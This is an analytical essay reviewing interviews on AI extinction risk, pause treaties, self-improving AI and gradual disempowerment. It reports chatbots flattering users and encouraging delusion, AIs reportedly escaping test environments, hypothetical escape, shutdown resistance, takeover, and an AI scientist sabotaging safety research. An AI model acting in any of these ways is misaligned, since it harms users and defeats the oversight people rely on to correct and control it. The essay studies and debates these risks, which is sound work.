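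Soares had already given his reasons the previous autumn, in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). When the host, Spencer Greenberg, asked him the title question, Soares said that building superhuman AI any time soon, with anything like modern methods or the current understanding of AI, "would be a death sentence". This claim is about what would happen if people built it, so a forecaster could accept it completely and still give humanity good odds if he expected governments to stop the building in time.

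Like Hoogland, Soares starts with how little direct control developers have over what they train. He says they grow an AI more than they build it. When ChatGPT flattered users too much, OpenAI couldn't find the part responsible and turn it off. According to Soares, the company could only tell the model to stop, and this largely didn't work.

His main analogy is with human evolution. Our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat well while such food was scarce. Once people could make whatever food they liked, the same taste led them to make Oreos. Natural selection likewise favoured people who had more children, but their descendants invented birth control. In each case, people wanted something slightly different from what evolution had been selecting for, and the difference had little effect until they became capable enough to act on it.

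Greenberg objected more than once that newer models behave much better than older ones. Soares answered that two theories both predict this. In one, developers are succeeding in making AIs care about the right things. In the other, the AIs have strange drives that happen to produce the right behaviour in training. In the language of probability, if $G$ is the theory of good drives, $W$ the theory of weird ones and $E$ the helpful behaviour, then

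$$\frac{P(G\mid E)}{P(W\mid E)}=\frac{P(G)}{P(W)}\times\frac{P(E\mid G)}{P(E\mid W)}.$$

If both theories predict the behaviour equally well, the last fraction is 1 and the odds stay where they started.

That is a good answer to people who find chatbots reassuring, but it isn't a reason for more pessimism either, so Soares's confidence must rest on something else. Some of it rests on cases where the two theories differ. For example, chatbots have encouraged users who were losing touch with reality, even though the same models, when asked in the abstract, say that such a person should get some sleep. He also argues, as Hoogland later did to Hsu, that many goals fit the same behaviour in training and that a powerful AI which doesn't care about people would kill them without malice.

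Soares gives further reasons in the Future of Life Institute's *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction* (2025). He argues that intelligence has threshold effects, repeats MIRI's view that humanity gets no second try, and compares alignment to computer security, where one overlooked flaw can ruin an otherwise sound design.

Hsu starts from a machine that people probably control and adds a chance that something goes wrong. Soares starts from a machine with drives nobody chose, and thinks people will survive only if developers hit a small target that they don't know how to aim at. His argument therefore isn't sloppy, because it doesn't need to move from a small risk to a large one.

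Soares's reasons may not justify so much confidence. For a superintelligence, once built, to cause extinction, it must want something its makers didn't intend, those wants must lead it to try to kill everyone, and it must succeed. If each step has a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones happen, the overall chance is 73%. Getting above 90% overall would require about 97% for each. A 73% chance of extinction is an excellent reason not to build a superintelligence, but it leaves far more room for doubt than Soares does.

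The second step looks the weakest, because wanting something slightly different is far from not caring about people at all. Humans invented birth control, but most still want children, and there are now over eight billion people. Soares would point to falling birth rates in rich countries, which he expects to be more telling. He may be right, but human evolution is a single case, and it isn't over yet.

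Tallinn raised a difficulty for the idea that there is no second try. He told Hsu that before anyone builds an AI that nobody can resist, there might be one that is just barely able to do massive damage and is tempted to try. Events could then go very differently from what theories about an all-powerful AI predict. If a clumsy first attempt failed, humanity would get something like a second try, though Tallinn didn't say this, and the attempt could still be terrible.

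### Ngo on Yudkowsky's confidence

Ngo has far more sympathy for Yudkowsky than for people who say that safety advocates are holding up utopia. He thinks the core argument, that you should be careful when building things smarter than you, is very solid. In his experience, critics keep retreating from it, first saying that such AI will never happen and later that the AIs seem nice for now.

But Ngo doesn't think the argument is detailed enough to support a much stronger conclusion than that. It was enough for him to spend his career on the problem, and he thinks many others should respond to it too. To be nearly certain of the outcome, people would need a version precise enough to prove things about. They would then know which goals are dangerous and how, and Ngo thinks that once you know what goal you want an AI to have, you have done most of the work of building it. That last step is optimistic,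 given Soares's central complaint that developers can't reliably give an AI the goal they have chosen.

When Huang asked why Yudkowsky is so sure, Ngo first pointed to a selection effect, saying that other people would have argued a less confident man out of his position long ago. He then criticised Yudkowsky's strongly Bayesian reasoning, which focuses on dividing belief among hypotheses. Ngo believes the hard part is thinking of the right hypothesis, which perhaps nobody has done yet.

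This is a better objection than Hsu's, and it applies to Soares's two theories. The formula divides belief only among the listed possibilities, here good drives and weird ones, so it leaves out others, such as an AI that cares somewhat about people but more about other things. The optimists' list may be incomplete too, so Ngo's point is a reason for everyone to be less confident. He told John Greer that the extreme scenarios, including the death of most or all humans, are plausible. He sometimes wonders whether he should sound more pessimistic to get this across, but he is "just a fairly happy guy".

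### Aliens again, and two possible cults

In February Hsu had wondered whether a superintelligence would be a descendant or an alien. By the time he met Tallinn, he was leaning towards alien. He thought a fully superhuman AI would very likely be an intelligence "that we won't really understand", nothing like a cute monkey that talks to us. Tallinn agreed and said that developers' evaluations amount to examining an alien that has just stepped out of the machine.

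Hsu pressed Tallinn with the questions a sceptical billionaire from an older industry might ask, starting with why people couldn't just switch AI off. Tallinn said they can do so now only because AI can't yet build and maintain its own infrastructure. Switching it off will become much harder once it can, he said, and companies have strong economic reasons to remove humans from that work. He compared this to the pandemic, saying the world had "kind of pulled the plug on COVID" but the virus is still going.

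Hsu also wanted an explicit story in which an AI escapes from a lab and copies itself around the world. Tallinn was reluctant, because every detail makes a story less likely, but he said that existing AIs had already got out of their test environments several times. Six months earlier, Soares had said that AIs trying to escape in the lab weren't close to succeeding. Tallinn preferred a scenario without a dramatic escape, in which the economy gradually turns towards serving AI and data centres outcompete farms for land.

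He wouldn't give Greer a p(doom) because he didn't want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. He did say that if he gave up on AI risk and spent his time dancing, his great hobby, "we are probably like 80, 80% doomed or something". He surely doesn't think the outcome depends on him alone, so the figure is better read as a rough guess at the risk if people like him stop trying. It isn't comparable to an estimate that assumes they will continue.

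Hsu told Tallinn that accelerationists and safety advocates both have a p(doom) above zero, and that even Altman admits this in public. The tail-risk argument relies on this agreement, but some people accept the probability and don't mind the outcome. Hsu says in the summer episode of Manifold that the filmmakers interviewed the AI researcher Joscha Bach at his California Institute for Machine Consciousness and Guillaume Verdon at Lighthaven, a Berkeley venue where AI safety people gather. Verdon had told Hsu that a static species dies out. Anyone who takes that view far enough would not see humanity's replacement by something better as a disaster to delay.

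Hsu had heard rumours of a "successionist death cult" at the core of some big labs, whose members look forward to a worthy successor and hope to upload themselves into it. Tallinn said such people exist, and that 10 or 15% would be a reasonable guess at their share. One fairly well-known researcher had told him not to worry, because humans are a "disposable species". As far as Tallinn could tell, the researcher was content to be exterminated along with his own children. Hsu replied, "Wow". He had hoped for a superhuman descendant himself, but his hopes had never gone that far. Tallinn, who grew up in the Soviet Union and distrusts lofty abstractions, thinks a grand future with transcendent beings should still be good by human standards.

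Hsu had asked Ngo a similar question about the Berkeley rationalists, the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings: to what extent are they a cult? Ngo asked in return to what extent the Royal Society had been one. He said that any group that believes something important and new will be somewhat cut off from the rest of society. Hsu admitted that he had been hoping for a spicier answer. The comparison is a little generous to the rationalists, because the early members of the Royal Society could settle many of their arguments by repeating an experiment, whereas if Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, nobody will get a second try at building it safely.

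## 2025 to late 2026: competition, self-improving AI and the case for a pause

In a game held at Tate Modern, the art museum in London, Hsu led the Chinese side and helped negotiate a pause in AI development. He played it about a year before his February 2026 interview with Hoogland, though Tallinn, who recalls taking part in a London exercise with Hsu, puts it about a year earlier than that. Hsu thought more than a hundred people were involved and said the UK government was one of the sponsors.

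At about the same point in the game, an American lab and a Chinese lab announced that they had AI systems that could do research on their own and improve themselves. The two sides then agreed to pause and to inspect each other's labs. Hsu said people thought this was maybe the best possible outcome, because they felt that safety would take more time than an unrestrained race would allow. His own team had no plan to attack, and he learned only afterwards that the American team had planned to launch all its nuclear weapons at China if the talks failed.

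The American threat can't have produced the deal, because the Chinese players didn't know about it. Hsu says they wanted to negotiate anyway, which is encouraging. But they could also have bargained too hard or walked out without knowing what would happen next.

One run of a game is very weak evidence of how often such talks would succeed. Researchers who study AI races this way look at many runs, as Gruetzemacher and Avin (2025) do with Intelligence Rising, a strategy game in which players act as governments and AI developers. Even a hundred successful runs wouldn't test the hardest part of a treaty, which is keeping it. Nobody at Tate Modern had to explain the pause to investors or search for a hidden data centre. Hsu later told Tallinn that it isn't easy to audit what is running in a data centre.

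A simple calculation shows how good the inspections would have to be. Suppose a country gains $g$ if it cheats and gets away with it, loses $c$ if inspectors catch it, and faces a probability $p$ of getting caught. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$p > \frac{g}{g+c}.$$

If leaders think the gain from secretly reaching superintelligence first is nine times the loss from getting caught, inspectors have to catch more than 90% of cheats to deter them. If they think the winner will control the world, hardly any inspection is good enough. But if they think nobody can control a superintelligence, $g$ is negative and they have no reason to cheat, however poor the inspections. So a real treaty would depend heavily on what the leaders believed about AI, and players at a museum may have very different beliefs from the people they represent.

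Tallinn also told Hsu that, unlike the London game, his own version would have four players: the AI companies, the US government, the Chinese government and the rest of the world. He thinks the companies have little free will, because they must keep releasing the best model they can. The US government is the most powerful player but gets most of its economic advantage from those companies. This seems an improvement, since the American team at Tate Modern could agree to a pause without an industry lobbying against it.

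### How an AI would improve itself

In the game, an announcement introduced self-improving AI. On the July 2026 episode of Manifold, which he recorded alone in a Taipei hotel, Hsu explained how he thinks it will arrive in reality.

He said AI already writes perhaps 90% or more of the code at the labs, but he thinks the bottleneck is training data and the model's architecture (the way information flows through the network), not code. The program that trains an enormous model may be only a few hundred lines long, because most of the work consists of matrix multiplications that existing software libraries carry out.

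The problem with data is mostly that it is expensive. To make models better at physics or mathematics, labs pay professors and postdocs to write out how they solve problems. Hsu can imagine a model producing such examples itself, using algebra or proof-checking software to make the results reliable.

He thinks architecture is underrated. With the same computing power, the best possible design might be 10 or 100 times better than today's. A model could propose a change to its own design and test it on a small version of itself, with eight or ten billion parameters. If the small version turned out smarter, the model would train a full-sized successor with the same change, and the successor should be better at proposing the next change.

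His example comes from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. A standard network passes information from each layer to the next. Researchers at ByteDance had proposed extra side channels, called hyper-connections, that also let a layer send information to layers much further on. These made training unstable. DeepSeek solved the problem by restricting the matrices that control the channels. Hsu, speaking from memory, said the restriction was on the squares of the entries, but in DeepSeek's published method, no entry is negative and every row and column adds up to one. Such matrices can mix signals but can't amplify them, and the product of any number of them is a matrix of the same kind. Without the restriction, a channel that strengthened a signal by 5% at every layer would make it about 130 times stronger after a hundred layers.

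Hsu chose this case because it didn't need an Einstein, only somebody to combine ingredients already in the literature. With ten options for one part of a network, twenty for another and thirty for a third, there are 6,000 possible designs, and he thinks the real number is far beyond what all the labs can test. A model could think through the combinations and try the most promising. He said he wouldn't be surprised if models could make innovations of this kind in "a year or two", and he expects faster progress on benchmarks to be the first sign. Because he considers the work very similar to mathematics and physics, he watches how models do in those subjects as an early indicator. Their results in mathematics have improved greatly since July.

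Hoogland's timeline is slightly longer. He told John Greer that AI could be doing all AI research within three years, though five years was more of a median guess, with a long tail after that.

The DeepSeek example is good evidence that AI can take over this kind of research, but weaker evidence that improvement will keep accelerating. A factor of 100 is fewer than seven doublings, so a model that found the best architecture would then have to look for gains elsewhere. Testing designs also takes computing power, and Hsu did add the condition that there be enough money, electricity and chips. Progress might come in a burst and then level off.

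Even a burst would make a pause much harder to enforce. The obvious method is to limit the computing power anyone may use for training, because giant data centres are hard to hide. But Hsu says much of the important research happens in small models. If researchers kept improving the architecture during the pause and reached a design 100 times more efficient, a training run within the limit could produce what would once have taken 100 times the limit.

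Capabilities could also grow without any new training. Hsu said that many copies of one model, with some generating ideas and others checking them, can do ten or more times better than a single copy. He cited a talk by the AI researcher Noam Brown, who pointed out that existing tests don't show what large teams of agents can do, partly because the teams take so long to test. A pause that stopped capabilities from growing would therefore have to cover small experiments and perhaps the use of existing models, which would make it much more intrusive than the agreement at Tate Modern.

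### Secretive American labs and cheap Chinese models

Hsu used a Chinese example because, he said, the Chinese labs are the only ones that still publish their results. He has no idea what the architecture of Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT is. When he talked to Ngo, Hsu praised this openness, saying that everybody in Chinese AI knows who made a method work and admires that person for it. At the American labs, he said, outsiders can't tell who is responsible for a good model. Ngo replied that he could usually find out by asking around, but granted that this was an insider's view.

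The Chinese labs have less computing power, partly because of American sanctions on chips and partly because investors have put far more money into the American companies. Hsu thinks this has made their models more efficient. He said GLM 5.2, from Z.ai, is nearly as good as the best American models at developing software and very cheap to run. On OpenRouter, a service that sends users' requests to whichever model they choose, Chinese models accounted for most of the growth in the preceding months, while use of American ones was roughly flat.

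Hsu warned that these figures count tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and that American tokens may cost five to ten times as much. At those prices, American companies would take 83% to 91% of the combined revenue even if Chinese models processed just as many tokens. The figures therefore show that many people find the Chinese models good enough, but not that China is about to take the lead.

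"Good enough" matters a lot for a pause because, if the American labs stopped on their own, their customers could already switch to another supplier, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. But openness also has an advantage, since an inspector would learn less from a lab that already explains its methods in detail. Under a treaty like the one at Tate Modern, the American companies might therefore have more secrets to lose.

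In his April Manifold interview with Tallinn, Hsu also said that companies in a "competitive cutthroat race" may be very happy to let their models modify themselves. Two years earlier, in May 2024, he had told Tallinn that he had never seen a field move so fast, which he attributed to money, talent, excitement and geopolitical competition. Even the early nuclear programmes moved more slowly, he said, because so few people understood the physics.

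He takes a more general version of this idea from Nick Land, a philosopher whom many accelerationists admire. Land argued in the 1990s that capital pays for new technology, which lets people accumulate more capital, and that this loop would eventually produce a superintelligence. On this view, it hardly matters what Altman or Elon Musk wants. Hsu told Tallinn that this "seems to be what's happening". But when Land told Hsu over lunch in early 2026 that he had never imagined things could turn out differently, Hsu thought, as he recalled to Hoogland, that anyone so confident in 1990 "must actually be insane".

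### Whether Hsu expects or wants a slowdown

It is reasonable to infer that Hsu thinks competition makes a slowdown unlikely, though he doesn't say so in the interviews with Hoogland and Ngo or in the summer episode. He describes a race in which every company gains by going faster, and he reports that many capabilities researchers expect to reach AGI before anyone solves the safety problem. When he asked Ngo about life over the next five or ten years, he set aside a "Butlerian jihad" as the exception that might stop it all.

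Other remarks are more favorable to a pause. He asked Tallinn about "a positive scenario where we do get to pause before it's too late", which suggests that he thinks a pause could be part of a good outcome. He also doesn't accept the usual objection that China would never agree. He had just visited AI researchers in Beijing and Shenzhen, and found them "less AGI-pilled" than Americans (less convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything) but quite used to the idea that the government can and should regulate companies. He thought that if China's political leaders came to feel deep down that the risk was existential, they would find it fairly natural to restrain the companies.

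In 2024 Hsu twice said "I like that idea" when Tallinn proposed a way of enforcing restraint. Tallinn suggested building AI chips that shut down unless they regularly receive digitally signed messages. He compared AI with synthetic organisms that biologists make dependent on a chemical not found in nature, so that the organisms die if they escape.

So he probably thinks a pause would be good if people could arrange it, that companies' incentives work against it, and that rivalry with China doesn't rule it out. These views fall short of campaigning for a pause. In the same 2024 conversation he admitted that he was so excited by the progress that he might be overlooking the long-term dangers. His film gives the subject some prominence, since the September 2026 episode by Hsu, Greer and Huang has chapters called "Techno Capital and the Pause Plea" and "Why Slow Down AI". It isn't clear from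 the titles which of the three makes the plea.

### Who could stop, and for how long

Tallinn has worked on this for longer than Hsu's other guests. In 2023 his Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most advanced models. He told Hsu that the institute chose a fixed period partly so that, when the deadline passed, it would be obvious that no pause would happen without government intervention.

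He thinks a company that slows down alone drops out of the race. According to Tallinn, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, once hoped to build a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safer. But a lab that is six months ahead can stop for only six months, and the plan failed when OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI appeared and the leading labs ended up close together. Tallinn was somewhat encouraged by Anthropic's recent decision to hold back the release of Mythos, and by calls for some kind of slowdown from Hassabis and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, at Davos in January.

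Some of the labs' staff want to go further. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Road to Superintelligence*, a 2026 episode of a law firm's podcast, Forrest discusses "Pacing the Frontier", a statement from 1,350 employees of frontier AI companies. The statement makes the capabilities researchers in Hsu's report seem less indifferent, since people can expect their employers to reach AGI before anyone has solved safety and still want them to slow down. Before a US–China meeting on AI planned for September, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that key groups might not engage until at least one of the two governments treated pacing as a possibility. It argued that the two countries need mutual self-interest for this, but not mutual trust.

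Hoogland runs an AI safety organisation but has doubts about a pause. He told Greer that he would love to have more time, but that everything depends on the details. When Greer asked whether China worried him, he said "No, not as much." He was more afraid that a pause could lock humanity into permanent technological stagnation, which would be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent.

This worry is more serious if a pause has to cover small experiments, as Hsu's account of self-improvement suggests. Governments that can prevent such research everywhere will have built a powerful enforcement system, and they may not want to dismantle it. It would help to agree in advance on what researchers must show before work resumes. But nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligence would be safe. If Hsu is right that nobody will ever prove it, a pause that requires proof would never end.

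Hoogland gave another reason for doubt when Hsu asked him whether safety researchers could succeed without a long pause. If labs could run a million copies of an AI scientist, most of the safety research ever done might happen in a very short time, just after the point at which the players at Tate Modern stopped, so a badly timed pause would lose that research.

Hoogland himself made most of the arguments against relying on this. The labs would have to devote enough of their computing power to safety, and so far more computing power has improved capabilities much more reliably than alignment. An AI scientist with its own aims might also sabotage the research, or align its successors with itself. So the plan works only if people can already trust the first AI scientists, and a pause shortly before they arrive might be the best use of the time.

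### Corruption, and what leaders believe

Ngo was warmer toward a pause, saying it "sounds good" if you can get a good setup, though he prefers to work on less blunt measures. He worries about how to build a mechanism that handles so much power without being easy to corrupt. He expects public alarm about AI to keep growing, and thinks the big uncertainty is where people will direct it.

With the chips that Hsu liked, whoever signs the messages could switch off everyone else's AI and leave their own running. If the chips needed signatures from both Washington and Beijing, neither could do this, but either could shut down the world's AI during a quarrel over something else. Requiring both signatures is clearly better, but it would still give a few officials a power that nobody has now.

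When Lei Huang asked about China, Ngo said that the clash of interests with America is "not that fundamental". The two countries aren't fighting over the same population or competing to colonise the world, and both have plenty of trouble at home. He suspects that America's internal divisions will be harder to overcome than its rivalry with China. This agrees with Hsu's impression from Beijing, but Ngo added that the two countries could still race each other over the precipice, especially if they think superintelligence will be extremely decisive, extremely quickly.

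That creates a problem for Hsu's plan to teach powerful people about recursive self-improvement. In the calculation above, a leader who learns that AI may soon improve itself will raise his estimate of $g$, the prize for cheating. The prize disappears only if he also believes that the winner couldn't control the result. The first belief is much easier to produce, because a demonstration of what AI can do is enough, while the second requires him to follow an argument about goals and training. Tallinn says the people who could talk to China mainly lack respect for what AI could be. If they gained that respect without also believing that AI would be uncontrollable, they might well respond by ordering more data centres.

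Ngo thinks something like this has already happened among the labs. In his account, OpenAI took AGI more seriously than DeepMind had, and Anthropic took it more seriously than OpenAI. Each newcomer claimed to care more about safety, and in many measurable ways did. But taking AGI seriously also made each of them better at advancing the frontier, which Ngo called "a rough trap". The founders of these labs knew the arguments about existential risk far better than most politicians will after watching a film.

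Hsu was right that China's leaders would have to feel the existential risk itself, so it makes sense that the film emphasizes that risk heavily. The concern is viewers who remember only the part about self-improvement.

### Losing control without a race to stop

A pause would do less about gradual disempowerment. Hsu gave Tallinn everyday examples of people handing decisions to AI, including trading stocks, buying plane tickets, choosing restaurants and getting advice about his love life. None is alarming by itself. People will get no announcement that they have handed over too much, unlike the players at Tate Modern, who knew when to negotiate because two labs made an announcement.

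Tallinn said competition could carry the process further. He asked Hsu to imagine an AI company that automates one job after another until it replaces its chief executive, then keeps developing AI with no people in it. Each step could make business sense. As more people lose their jobs, he added, businesses have less reason to serve them, which makes replacing the remaining workers even more profitable.

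A limit on training would slow this down, since weaker models can replace fewer people. But it wouldn't stop companies or governments from giving more decisions to the models they already have. Ngo's story of a gradual takeover also begins with a domestic political conflict, which a treaty with China wouldn't settle. Tallinn's idea of a good future is to slow down a lot and adopt the AI tools that exist now. That would give people more time to notice what they were giving away, but they would still need rules about which decisions must stay with humans. Hsu hasn't said what he thinks those rules should be.
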